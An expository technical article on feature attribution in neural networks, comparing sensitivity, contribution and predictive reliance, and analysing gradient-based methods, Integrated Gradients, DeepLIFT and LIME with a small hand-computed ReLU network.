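# Linear surrogates and products of layer weights as measures of input importance in neural networks

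## What it means for an input to be important to a network

A neural network is a function that turns a list of numbers into a score. It might turn pixel values into a score for "cat", or a customer's details into an insurance premium. People who rely on a network often want to know how much each input mattered to the result. In machine learning, feature attribution is the attempt to answer this question with one number per input, and the list of these numbers is called an attribution. Many attribution methods treat the network as if it were linear, meaning that its output is a weighted sum of its inputs. Some replace the network with a linear model, called a linear surrogate, and use that model's coefficients as measures of importance. Others multiply together the weights that connect each layer of the network to the next.

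Methods for measuring input importance often disagree about the same prediction. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of one prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Some of that disagreement may be error, but some arises because "importance" can refer to several quantities.

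### Layers, weights and ReLU

A network consists of units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies each value from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant called the bias. A unit with two inputs computes z = w1·x1 + w2·x2 + b. The unit then applies an activation function to z and passes the result to the next layer. A common activation function is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive values unchanged and turns negative values into zero, so relu(3) = 3 and relu(−3) = 0. The last layer often has no activation function and outputs z directly.

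Without activation functions, a network of any depth would equal a single linear model, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum. Its coefficient for an input would be the product of the weights along each path from that input to the output, summed over all paths. With ReLU, the output is still a linear function of the inputs plus a constant as long as the same units stay on (z above zero) and the same units stay off. When a change in the inputs switches a unit on or off, the coefficients can change.

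### Sensitivity, contribution and predictive reliance

Suppose someone asks how important age is to a network that sets insurance premiums. They may want to know how much the premium would change if the customer were slightly older. This is the network's sensitivity to age, and the slope of the output with respect to age (its partial derivative) measures it.

They may instead want to know how much of this customer's premium is due to age. This is contribution, and measuring it requires a reference input, called the baseline, because an age of 60 adds to the premium only relative to some other age. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) justifies the baseline by arguing that when people blame something for an outcome, they compare what happened with what would have happened without it.

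Or they may want to know how much less accurate the premiums would be, over all customers, if the network had no useful information about age. This quantity, predictive reliance, is defined over a whole dataset with known right answers, whereas sensitivity and contribution are defined for one customer at a time.

*Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022) points out that sensitivity and contribution have different units. Sensitivity is measured in units of output per unit of input (dollars per year of age), and contribution in units of output (dollars). Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, call slopes "local" attributions and contributions "global" ones. These names are slightly misleading, since both describe a single prediction.

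### Why linear models are attractive

In a linear model y = β0 + β1·x1 + … + βp·xp whose inputs vary independently, the sensitivity to input i is the coefficient βi at every point. The contribution of input i is βi times the difference between the input's value and its baseline.

A common test of predictive reliance shuffles one input's values across the dataset, so that each case receives some other case's value, and measures how much the squared error grows. Bladen, Cutler and Wisler (2025) derive this increase in *Mathematical Theory of Collinearity Effects on Machine Learning Variable Importance Measures*. The shuffle changes each prediction by βi times the difference between two unrelated draws of xi. The mean square of that difference is twice the variance of xi, so the mean squared error grows by 2βi²·Var(xi), provided that the fitted coefficients are the true ones. Refitting the model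 without the input raises the error by half as much, βi²·Var(xi), because the refitted model in effect uses the input's average where the shuffled data supply wrong values. This second quantity is also the input's share of the variance that the model explains. Grömping (2007), in *Estimators of Relative Importance in Linear Regression Based on Variance Decomposition*, accordingly says that relative importance has a simple and unique answer when the inputs are uncorrelated.

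| Question | Answer in a linear model with independent inputs | Units |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | βi | output per unit of input |
| Contribution | βi × (value − baseline value) | output |
| Predictive reliance (shuffling) | 2βi² × variance of the input | output squared |

All three answers therefore follow from the coefficients and the location and spread of the inputs. A linear surrogate for a network would be very useful if its coefficients were right.

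Even here, the three answers can rank the inputs differently. Ancona and colleagues give the example of two investments whose value in ten years is C = 1.05·x1 + 10·x2. An extra dollar in x2 yields nearly ten times as much as an extra dollar in x1. But if someone put $100,000 into x1 and $1,000 into x2, x1 contributes $105,000 and x2 contributes $10,000, measured against a baseline of zero. (The paper gives the second contribution as $1,000, but its total of $115,000 requires $10,000.) Statisticians had drawn similar distinctions long before. Grömping (2015), in *Variable importance in regression models*, reports that Achen's 1982 book on regression separated theoretical importance (the raw coefficient), level importance (the coefficient times the input's mean) and dispersion importance (the coefficient rescaled by the input's spread). Raw coefficients also depend on units. Recording height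 in metres instead of centimetres multiplies its coefficient by 100.

Correlation between inputs causes a bigger problem. The slope of the linear model is still βi, and the contributions still add up, but two ways of measuring predictive reliance now disagree. Bladen and colleagues consider a pair of nearly identical inputs. A model with coefficients 2 and 2 for the pair predicts almost exactly as well as one with 4 and 0. Shuffling an input whose coefficient is 4 would ruin the predictions, yet refitting without that input would barely affect them, because the other input carries almost the same information. Shuffling therefore measures importance to this model, while refitting measures importance to the prediction task. The shared variance also includes a term that belongs to both inputs jointly, and there is no obvious rule for dividing it. With a flexible model, shuffling itself becomes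 suspect. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) argues that it misleads when the inputs are correlated, because it creates combinations of values that the data never contained. Correlation also allows suppressor variables, which carry no information about the target alone but receive a coefficient because they cancel noise in another input. For these reasons *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) allows a coefficient to be read directly as importance only when the inputs are uncorrelated and on the same scale.

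### How a nonlinear network separates the answers

Sundararajan and colleagues use a network with one input and one ReLU, f(x) = 1 − relu(1 − x). Its output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so the sensitivity is zero. But moving the input from a baseline of x = 0 to x = 2 raises the output from 0 to 1, so the input's contribution is 1.

Predictive reliance differs again because it depends on the data. Suppose half the cases in a dataset have x = 0, half have x = 2, and the network's output is always right. Shuffling x then makes half the predictions wrong by 1, which raises the mean squared error from 0 to 0.5. If every case instead lies above x = 1, shuffling x changes no predictions, so the reliance is zero. The slope and the contribution at x = 2 are the same in both datasets.

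The ranking of two inputs at the same point can reverse depending on whether importance means sensitivity or contribution to the output. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* uses the function sin(x1) + cos(x2) at (0, 0) as an example. The slopes there are 1 for x1 and 0 for x2, so only small changes in x1 affect the output to first order. But the output is 1, and all of it comes from cos(x2).

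One can convert any of these answers into the others in a linear model, but not in a neural network, where the slope at one point does not determine how the function behaves further away.

### Baselines, completeness and faithfulness

Common baselines are a vector of zeros, the average of the data, a sample of real inputs, and, for images, a blurred copy. *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions* (Haug, Zürn and colleagues, 2021) found that the choice of baseline can significantly change the quality of attributions on tabular data, and that simple defaults such as the zero vector are still common in practice. In images that code black as 0, a zero baseline can leave a black pixel with no contribution, even where its blackness identifies the object. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) similarly observes that an input with a large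 coefficient gets almost no credit when its value is near the baseline. Such an input still matters to the model, even though it made little difference in that one case.

When inputs interact, the baseline also determines how credit is divided among them. Sarpong and Commey give the example of f(x1, x2) = x1·x2 at the point (1, 1), using Integrated Gradients, a method that averages the slope along the straight line from the baseline to the input. With the baseline (0, 0), each input gets 1/2. With the baseline (1, 0), x1 gets 0 and x2 gets 1 because only x2 changed, and both results are correct for their respective baselines.

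Both also satisfy completeness, which requires the attributions to add up to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline, or simply to the output at the input if the baseline output is zero. Completeness is a useful but weak check because it tests only the total. An attribution that credited the smaller investment above with the whole $115,000 would satisfy it and still be wrong.

Such an attribution lacks faithfulness, which is agreement between the attribution and what the network does when its inputs change. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), Jacovi and Goldberg argue that faithfulness must be kept separate from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation looks to people. A map that highlights a cat's ears may be plausible even if the network responds to a sofa in the image. They find no consistent formal definition of faithfulness in the literature,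 and they argue for treating it as a matter of degree because nearly every method fails on some counterexample.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) makes the idea more exact by defining faithfulness relative to a stated set of interventions and a tolerance. The scores must predict the observed effects of those interventions to within the tolerance. This seems right, because an attribution can be faithful for some changes and unfaithful for others. In the one-ReLU network, the slope of zero at x = 2 correctly predicts that moving x to 1.9 has no effect, but wrongly predicts the same for moving x to 0.

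Faithfulness correlation, a common score, comes from Bhatt and colleagues, and *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) restates it formally. To compute it, one picks random groups of inputs of a fixed size, sets each group to its baseline values, and correlates the drop in the output with the sum of the group's attributions. Multiplying every attribution by ten leaves the score unchanged, so it tests only their proportions. Ancona and colleagues propose a stricter condition, under which the sum must equal the drop for every group of a given size. One number per input cannot represent the joint effects of several inputs, and they prove that the five methods they study meet the condition for all group sizes only if the model behaves linearly, in which case all five give the same numbers.

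Papers define "faithful" differently. *The Weighted Möbius Score* (Jiang and Steinert-Threlkeld, 2023) calls a method faithful if it never credits a group of inputs with an effect that involves none of them, which is a much weaker requirement.

### Five ways to make a network linear

Since a real network is not linear, a method that treats it as linear has to get its coefficients from somewhere. The main options are these:

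- Take the slope of the network at one input. The slopes are the coefficients of the flat surface that touches the network's output at that point. Gradient times input multiplies each slope by the input's value.
- Run the network on many inputs and fit a linear model to its outputs, as LIME does with altered copies of a single input. The match between the two sets of outputs is the surrogate's fidelity.
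- Multiply the raw weights along the paths from each input to the output and ignore the activation functions. Garson's and Olden's methods are of this kind.
- Start from the output score and share it out backwards, layer by layer, in proportion to each unit's contribution to the next layer. This is relevance propagation.
- Run the network once, record the state of its nonlinear parts and hold that state constant. What remains is linear, for that input.

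Ancona and colleagues write the slope as a sum over all paths from the input to the output. Each path contributes the product of its weights and the slopes of the activation functions along it. A ReLU's slope is 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off, so a path through a unit that is off adds nothing to the network's slope, while a raw weight product counts that path in full.

### A small network with known behaviour

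Judging these methods on real networks is hard. Jiang and Steinert-Threlkeld note that the true attributions are often unavailable for real tasks, and Sundararajan and colleagues that a strange attribution may reflect a misbehaving network as easily as a bad method. A network small enough to work out by hand avoids both problems. The following one has two inputs, four hidden units and one output:

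f(x1, x2) = relu(x1) + relu(−x1) + 0.5·relu(x2) − 0.5·relu(−x2)

| Hidden unit | Weight from x1 | Weight from x2 | Bias | Weight to output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| h2 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| h3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| h4 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −0.5 |

The output unit has no bias and no activation function. For any x1, at most one of h1 and h2 is active, and together they produce |x1|. The units h3 and h4 combine the positive and negative parts of x2 to produce 0.5·x2. The network therefore computes exactly |x1| + 0.5·x2.

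| x1 | x2 | Output | Slope for x1 | Slope for x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | undefined | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 2.5 | +1 | 0.5 |
| −2 | 1 | 2.5 | −1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | −1 | 1.5 | +1 | 0.5 |
| −0.5 | 3 | 2 | −1 | 0.5 |

An accurate measure of sensitivity assigns x2 a slope of 0.5 everywhere, and x1 a slope of +1 when x1 is positive and −1 when x1 is negative. At x1 = 0 the function has a corner, so the slope for x1 is undefined there. No single coefficient for x1 is right over the whole range. A coefficient of zero would be wrong nearly everywhere, because away from the corner a small change in x1 moves the output twice as far as the same change in x2.

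Contributions are equally clear once the baseline is fixed. Changing x1 has the same effect whatever the value of x2, so there is no joint effect to divide between them. Relative to the baseline (0, 0), x1 contributes |x1| and x2 contributes 0.5·x2, which at (2, 1) are 2 and 0.5. Relative to (−2, 0), x1 contributes 0 at the same point because |−2| = |2|, and x2 still contributes 0.5. Predictive reliance is undefined for this network without a dataset and a target, and it depends on how widely |x1| and x2 vary in that dataset.

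## Taking the network's slope at one input

The most direct way to get a linear surrogate is to take the slopes of the network's output at the input being explained. These slopes, one for each input value, make up the gradient, which can be computed in a single backward pass through the network. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, describe an early use by Simonyan and colleagues in image recognition. For each pixel, Simonyan's group took the slopes of a class score with respect to the red, green and blue values and kept the largest absolute value.

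### The linear approximation and its error

Write ∇f(x0) for the gradient of f at the input x0. The first-order Taylor approximation of f near x0 is

f(x) ≈ f(x0) + ∇f(x0)·(x − x0)

where the dot means that one multiplies matching entries and adds up the products. If f has continuous second derivatives, the error is exactly ½(x − x0)ᵀH(x − x0), where H is the matrix of second derivatives at some point between x0 and x. If M is the most by which H can stretch any vector, the error is at most ½M times the squared distance from x0. For f(x) = x² at x0 = 3, the slope is 6. At x = 3.1 the approximation gives 9.6 and the true value is 9.61. At x = 4 it gives 15 and the true value is 16, so ten times the distance brings a hundred times the error.

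ReLU networks have no curvature of this kind, only flat pieces that meet at corners. The approximation is exact until some unit switches on or off, and its error can then grow quickly. For the running network |x1| + 0.5·x2, the approximation at (2, 1) is x1 + 0.5·x2. It is still exact at (0.1, 1), where the output is 0.6, but at (−2, 1) it gives −1.5 while the network's output is 2.5.

### The slope as a product of masked weights

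Ruiz, Agudo and Moreno-Noguer (2021), in *Generating Attribution Maps with Disentangled Masked Backpropagation*, write out the linear function that a ReLU network applies to a given input. For one input, a diagonal matrix D with a 1 for each unit that is on and a 0 for each unit that is off (a mask) can replace the activation functions. With hidden weights W, hidden biases b, output weights w and output bias c, a network with one hidden layer becomes

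f(x) = wᵀD(Wx + b) + c = (wᵀDW)x + (wᵀDb + c)

The first bracket is the gradient, and the second is a constant built from the biases. Each further layer adds another weight matrix and mask to the product, and each bias reaches the output through the masked weights of the layers above it.

In the running network all biases are zero, so only the first bracket remains:

| Hidden unit | z at (2, 1) | Mask | Adds to slopes | z at (−2, 1) | Mask | Adds to slopes |
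|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 2 | 1 | (1, 0) | −2 | 0 | (0, 0) |
| h2 | −2 | 0 | (0, 0) | 2 | 1 | (−1, 0) |
| h3 | 1 | 1 | (0, 0.5) | 1 | 1 | (0, 0.5) |
| h4 | −1 | 0 | (0, 0) | −1 | 0 | (0, 0) |
| Total | | | (1, 0.5) | | | (−1, 0.5) |

Both totals match the slopes of |x1| + 0.5·x2.

Gradient times input turns these sensitivities into something like contributions. At (2, 1) it gives x1 a score of 1 × 2 = 2 and x2 a score of 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, which add up to the output, 2.5. At (−2, 1) the slope and the value of x1 are both negative, so the scores are again 2 and 0.5. In both cases these are the true contributions relative to a baseline of (0, 0). (One rule for relevance propagation gives the same scores in ReLU networks, up to a scaling factor.)

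### How far a linear piece extends

*Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) defines a linear region as a connected set of inputs in which no unit crosses zero. The running network has four regions, one for each combination of signs of x1 and x2, but only two linear functions, because crossing x2 = 0 turns h3 off and h4 on without changing the slope. The paper notes that neighbouring regions can share a function, for example when a whole layer is off.

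In large networks the regions can be very small. According to *Effects of Data Geometry in Early Deep Learning* (2023), the distance from an input to the nearest boundary scales as one over the number of neurons. *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (2018) trained a network with one hidden layer of 100 units on 128 points and found its regions too small to guarantee anything useful about the network's behaviour near an input. The paper therefore adds a term to the training objective to push boundaries away from the training points.

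Region size also depends on training. *Bounding The Number of Linear Regions in Local Area for Neural Networks* (2020) found that the average distance from a data point to the nearest boundary grew and then shrank as a classifier made 20 passes through its data. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) gives theoretical reasons to expect fewer regions per unit of space in networks that learn low-dimensional representations.

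The slope can be informative even when the region is small, because a network can approximate a gentle curve with thousands of short pieces whose slopes differ only slightly. How informative it is depends on how much it changes over the range of inputs the user has in mind.

### Saturation

Gradient times input works worst where the function has levelled off. For example, 1 − relu(1 − x) has a slope of 0 at x = 2, so x gets a score of 0, even though changing x from a baseline of 0 to 2 raises the output by 1.

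Removing inputs one at a time does not always help. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) gives the example of a network with two inputs that computes 1 − relu(1 − x1 − x2). Its output is 1 whenever the inputs sum to at least 1. At (1, 1) both slopes are zero, and setting either input to 0 leaves the output at 1, so both tests give both inputs a score of zero, even though setting both inputs to 0 would lower the output to 0. A linear model fitted only to outputs near (1, 1), as LIME might do with a narrow neighbourhood, would have the same problem.

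Saturation also occurs in full-sized networks. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016) multiplied the pixel values of 30 random photographs by a factor between 0 and 1 and passed the results to Inception, an image classifier. Once the factor exceeded 0.6, the activations in Inception's deepest layer (50,176 units) had a cosine distance of less than 0.01 from those for the full image. Cosine distance ignores overall size, but the ordinary distance between the activations levelled off too. The gradient at the full image is therefore taken in a range where the activations change little. Sundararajan and colleagues report that gradients can pick out irrelevant parts of such images.

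Scores can also jump when the input barely changes. Shrikumar and colleagues give the example of relu(x − 10). Gradient times input gives x a score of 0 when x is just below 10 and a score slightly over 10 when x is just above it, although the output has barely risen from zero. The score for x exceeds the output because it leaves out the bias, which contributes −10.

### Where the biases go

Gradient times input adds up to the output in the running network because the network has no biases. If h1 is given a bias of −1 and h2 a bias of 1, the network computes |x1 − 1| + 0.5·x2. The slopes at (2, 1) are still 1 and 0.5, so the scores are still 2 and 0.5, which sum to 2.5, but the output is now 1.5. The score for x1 is also wrong as a contribution relative to zero, because |2 − 1| equals |0 − 1|, so moving x1 from 0 to 2 doesn't change the output.

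Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, deal with the shortfall by giving the biases scores of their own. Multiplying the inputs and all the biases of a ReLU network by a positive number k multiplies the output by k. It follows that

f(x) = ∇f(x)·x + the sum, over all biases, of (bias × slope of the output with respect to that bias)

In the altered network at (2, 1), h1 is on, so its bias contributes −1 × 1 = −1, while h2 is off, so its bias contributes 0. The total is 2 + 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, which matches the network's output. Srinivas and Fleuret call this the full-gradient decomposition. It extends to other activation functions and to normalisation layers, which act as implicit biases because they shift values by stored averages. In practical networks, they often found these implicit biases to be much larger than the explicit ones.

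For 1 − relu(1 − x) at x = 2, the decomposition gives the output bias a score of 1, the hidden bias 0 and the input 0. The authors count this as an advantage because the scores account for the whole output without requiring a baseline. The scores describe the flat piece correctly, but they don't show what x contributed. They only attribute the output to a constant that would be there whatever x was.

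Srinivas and Fleuret also prove that one score per input is not enough, in general, if the scores must depend only on the linear function in force in the current region and must also allow one to recover the output from the scores and the input. A linear function of D inputs has D slopes and a constant, and D scores cannot in general encode all D + 1 numbers. To draw a single heat map, Srinivas and Fleuret rescale the bias scores, drop their signs and add them to the input scores, so the map itself no longer adds up to the output.

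One can instead build a network without biases. Multiplying its input by a positive factor multiplies every unit's z by the same factor, so no unit switches and the gradient stays the same as the input shrinks toward zero. In *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021) prove that gradient times input equals Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline for such networks. They trained three image classifiers on ImageNet with and without biases. Top-5 accuracy is the share of images whose correct label is among the network's five highest-scoring labels.

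| Network | Top-5 accuracy with biases | Without biases | Gap between the two attributions, with biases | Without biases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 79.21% | 78.54% | 79.0% | 1.2% |
| VGG16 | 90.44% | 90.25% | 97.8% | 0.4% |
| ResNet-50 (a variant) | 92.56% | 91.12% | 93.8% | 0.0% |

The gap is the mean relative difference between gradient times input and Integrated Gradients. The small gaps that remain without biases come from computing Integrated Gradients numerically. Removing the biases lowers accuracy by a modest 0.2 to 1.4 percentage points, though Hesse and colleagues advise checking the drop for each new network. It also forces the output to be zero when the input is zero, and it restricts the user to a zero baseline.

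### Averaging the slope from a baseline

Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced, repairs saturation in ordinary networks. The score for input i, with baseline x′, is

(xi − x′i) × the average of ∂f/∂xi along the straight line from x′ to x

For 1 − relu(1 − x) with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 over the first half of the path to x = 2 and 0 over the second half. The average slope of ½ times the distance of 2 gives a score of 1. Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, since adding up slopes along a path gives the total change. In practice, one computes the gradient at evenly spaced points on the line. Sundararajan and colleagues find that 20 to 300 points usually give a total within 5% of the right value, though they used up to 1,000 for a translation network.

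The straight line is a choice, because any other steadily rising path would also give scores that add up. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that it is the only single path that always treats interchangeable inputs alike. Even so, for min(x1, x2) at (1, 3) with a zero baseline, Integrated Gradients gives x1 all the credit, whereas changing the inputs one at a time and averaging over both orders gives each input ½. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer over the other is somewhat subjective.

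DeepLIFT, the method of Shrikumar and colleagues, replaces slopes with finite differences. It runs the network on the baseline and on the input, and records how much each unit changed. Its basic rule for an activation function, the Rescale rule, divides the change in the unit's output by the change in its z. DeepLIFT then multiplies these ratios, called multipliers, and the weights backwards through the network, as one would with slopes.

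For 1 − relu(1 − x1 − x2) at (1, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0), the hidden unit's z falls from 1 to −1 and its output falls from 1 to 0, so the multiplier is ½. Each input has a weight of −1 into this unit, and the unit has a weight of −1 into the output, so each input gets (−1) × ½ × (−1) × 1 = ½. The two scores add up to the output's full rise from 0 to 1. For relu(x − 10), x now gets a score equal to the output, so the jump disappears too.

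All this takes one backward pass, but DeepLIFT's scores can depend on how a network computes its function as well as on the function itself. Sundararajan and colleagues give two networks that agree on every input:

- relu(relu(x1) − 1 − relu(x2))
- relu(relu(x1 − 1) − relu(x2))

At (3, 1) with a zero baseline, the Rescale rule gives (1.5, −0.5) for the first network and (2, −1) for the second. In the first network, the outer unit's z starts at −1 and its output stays at zero until z passes zero, so its multiplier is ½. In the second, z starts at zero and the multiplier is 1. Integrated Gradients gives (1.5, −0.5) for both networks because it uses only the slopes of the whole function.

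### What the choice of baseline brings in

Gradient times input also has a baseline, zero, although users do not have to state it. Shrikumar and colleagues point out that multiplying a slope by the input's value amounts to measuring the input's distance from zero. In Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, the baseline is an explicit choice. Sarpong and Commey argue that no attribution method is free of assumptions, and they want studies to report the baseline.

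Shrikumar and colleagues suggest choosing a baseline by asking what one wants to measure differences against. For handwritten digits on a black background, they use an all-black image. For DNA sequences, they use the expected frequencies of the four letters, or average the scores over many shuffled copies of the sequence. Sundararajan and colleagues look for a baseline with an output near zero, but warn that this is not enough. For example, an imperceptibly altered photograph of a microscope could score zero for "elephant", but using it as the baseline could leave traces of the alteration in the attributions.

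With a baseline, the scores also depend on the route between two points, even when the user cares about only one of them. In the running network with a baseline of (−2, 0), both Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT give x1 a score of −1 at (1, 1), 0 at (2, 1) and 2 at (4, 1), although the slope for x1 is +1 at all three points. These scores are correct as contributions. For example, x1 scores 0 at (2, 1) because moving it from −2 to 2 leaves the output unchanged. Srinivas and Fleuret construct a similar case, in which Integrated Gradients reverses its ranking of two inputs within a single linear region. They call the result counter-intuitive, which it is only if one reads the scores as sensitivities.

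Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Network Attributions*, object that the score for one input depends on the values of the others. For the product a·b with a baseline of (2, 2), Integrated Gradients gives a = 3 a score of about 3.5 when b = 5, and about 51 when b = 100. They regard this as a bias, because a and its baseline are the same in both cases. But raising a from 2 to 3 adds 5 to the product when b is 5, and 100 when b is 100, so a higher score in the second case seems reasonable for an explanation of that one output. Their alternative holds a at 3 and averages the output over all values of the other inputs. This measures the effect of a in general, but gives up completeness.

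### How close other attributions must stay to gradient times input

Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, show that some popular requirements leave an attribution method little freedom when the model is nearly linear. They consider any method with these properties:

- It is complete with respect to a fixed baseline x′.
- It gives zero to an input that never affects the output. (They call this sensitivity, but it is unrelated to the size of the slope.)
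- It is linear, so that the attribution for a weighted sum of two models is the same weighted sum of their attributions.

Taylor's formula splits a smooth model into a constant, one linear term per input, and a curved remainder. Because the attribution method is linear, it can treat these parts separately. If a term involves only xi, all of its change must be attributed to xi, since every other input gets zero and the total is fixed. Each input therefore receives slope × (input − baseline) from its linear term, which is gradient times input if the baseline is zero and the slopes are taken at the input. Only the remainder's attribution is still undetermined.

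Taimeskhanov and Garreau bound the attribution of the remainder under three further conditions. Every input must lie between 0 and 1, the model must have continuous second derivatives, and the method must be stable, meaning that changing the model's output by at most δ everywhere changes the attribution by at most L·δ. The attribution of the remainder then has length at most L·d·M/2, where d is the number of inputs and M is the model's largest curvature. For a linear model, M is zero and every such method gives the same attribution.

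For real networks the limit can be very loose. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has d = 150,528. Integrated Gradients does not even meet the stability condition. Adding a ripple such as ε·sin(k(x1 − x2)) to a model never changes its output by more than ε. But at (1, 1), with a zero baseline, it changes the score for x1 by εk, which can be as large as one likes. (A direct calculation still keeps Integrated Gradients within M√d/2 of slope × (input − baseline) on the same range of inputs.)

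ReLU networks have corners, so the theorem does not cover them directly. Taimeskhanov and Garreau extend it by rounding off the corners and shrinking the rounding, but the curvature at each corner then grows without limit, and so does the bound. In the running network with a baseline of (−2, 0), slope × (input − baseline) at (2, 1) gives (4, 0.5), while the true contributions are (0, 0.5). The gaps of 79% to 98% that Hesse and colleagues measured in ordinary image classifiers also suggest that the methods can differ widely in practice. The theorem is better read as explaining why many methods agree when the model is close to linear between the baseline and the input.

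### Why matching the output at one input proves little

The coefficients of the masked weight product are correct as slopes, but the product's exact match to the network's output does not prove this. Wang and colleagues observe that infinitely many sets of d scores can match a single prediction.

At (2, 1), any coefficients with 2·a1 + a2 = 2.5 reproduce the running network's output. A small change in x1 tells them apart:

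| Coefficients | Output at (2, 1) | Predicted output at (2.1, 1) | Actual output at (2.1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.5) | 2.5 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| (0, 2.5) | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| (1.25, 0) | 2.5 | 2.625 | 2.6 |
| (−10, 22.5) | 2.5 | 1.5 | 2.6 |

Coefficients can pass the same test at many inputs and still be wrong if they may change each time. For example, each coefficient can be set to its input multiplied by the output and divided by the sum of the squared inputs. This recipe uses nothing about the network except its output, yet it reproduces that output at every nonzero input. At (2, 1) it gives 2.5/5 × (2, 1) = (1, 0.5), which happens to be the true gradient. At (2, −1), where the output is 1.5, it gives (0.6, −0.3), which reproduces the output exactly but has the wrong sign for x2.

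The same objection applies to any linear map recomputed for each input, including a transformer with its attention patterns held constant for one prompt. Determining d slopes and a constant from outputs alone requires at least d + 1 inputs from the same linear region, spread out in every direction, and a single set of coefficients that fits them all.

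## Fitting a linear model to the network's outputs

Fitting one linear model to a network's outputs at many inputs does not require access to the network's weights, so it works with any model you can query. The result depends heavily on the choice of inputs and how much each counts in the fit.

### One linear model for a whole dataset

A global surrogate is a single linear model that stands in for the network across a dataset. One runs the network on every row, sets the true labels aside, and finds the constant and coefficients that minimise

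the sum, over all rows, of (f(x) − β0 − β1·x1 − … − βd·xd)²

This is ordinary least squares with the network's outputs as the target. The surrogate's fidelity is

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared differences between the outputs and their mean)

Suppose the dataset for the running network, |x1| + 0.5·x2, holds the nine combinations in which x1 and x2 are each −1, 0 or 1. Least squares gives the surrogate 2/3 + 0·x1 + 0.5·x2, with an R² of 0.43. The coefficient for x1 is zero because the falling and rising halves of |x1| cancel, even though x1 accounts for 57% of the variance in the output. If x1 takes the values 0, 1 and 2 instead, the surrogate for the same network is x1 + 0.5·x2, with an R² of 1.

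*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) distinguishes fidelity on a finite set of points from exact agreement over the whole domain. On the second dataset, for example, a surrogate with a perfect score is still wrong for every negative x1. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) warns that a global surrogate may smooth away distinct regimes, as the first dataset illustrates. High fidelity to the network also doesn't guarantee accuracy on the task. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) found high-fidelity surrogates that predicted the real targets less well than linear models trained directly on the data.

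### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which fits a separate linear model around each prediction:

1. Make many altered copies of the input.
2. Run the network on each copy.
3. Give each copy a weight that falls with its distance from the original, usually exp(−distance²/(2ν²)), where ν is the kernel width.
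4. Fit a linear model by weighted least squares, often with a penalty or selection step that leaves only a few nonzero coefficients, and report the largest ones.

The standard software for tabular data uses binned inputs instead of raw values to fit the linear model. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) describes its default settings. The software cuts each input's range into four bins, each holding a quarter of the training data. To make each of 5,000 copies, it picks a bin at random for each input and draws a value from a bell curve cut off at the bin's edges. For each input, the linear model receives a 1 if the copy's value is in the same bin as the original's and a 0 otherwise. The squared distance between a copy and the original is the number of inputs whose bin changed. The software draws each input independently, so the copies don't preserve correlations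 between inputs in the training data.

Each coefficient therefore belongs to a statement such as "x1 is between 0 and 1". With a wide kernel and many copies, the coefficient equals the average output when the statement is true minus the average output when it is false, so it is a kind of contribution with the other bins as the baseline.

Suppose the training data for the running network are spread evenly between −2 and 2, so the bin edges are at −1, 0 and 1. The average of |x1| is 0.5 in the two middle bins and 1.5 in the two outer ones. At x1 = 0.5, the coefficient for x1 is 0.5 − (1.5 + 0.5 + 1.5)/3 = −0.67. This correctly indicates that the output tends to be lower in this bin than elsewhere, but someone who took it for a slope would conclude that raising x1 lowers the output, when the slope is +1.

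### What the coefficients converge to

*Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) derives the values that the coefficients of a simplified version of LIME approach as the number of copies grows. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* extends the analysis to a version close to the default.

| | *Explaining the Explainer* | *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* |
|---|---|---|
| Model to explain | linear | any bounded model |
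| Bins | exact quantiles of a Gaussian (normal) distribution | any |
| Distance | between the raw inputs | number of changed bins (the default) |
| Penalty or feature selection | none | none |
| Number of copies | large | large |

The software penalizes large coefficients by default. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* reports that this penalty makes almost no difference with 5,000 copies, unless the kernel is narrow.

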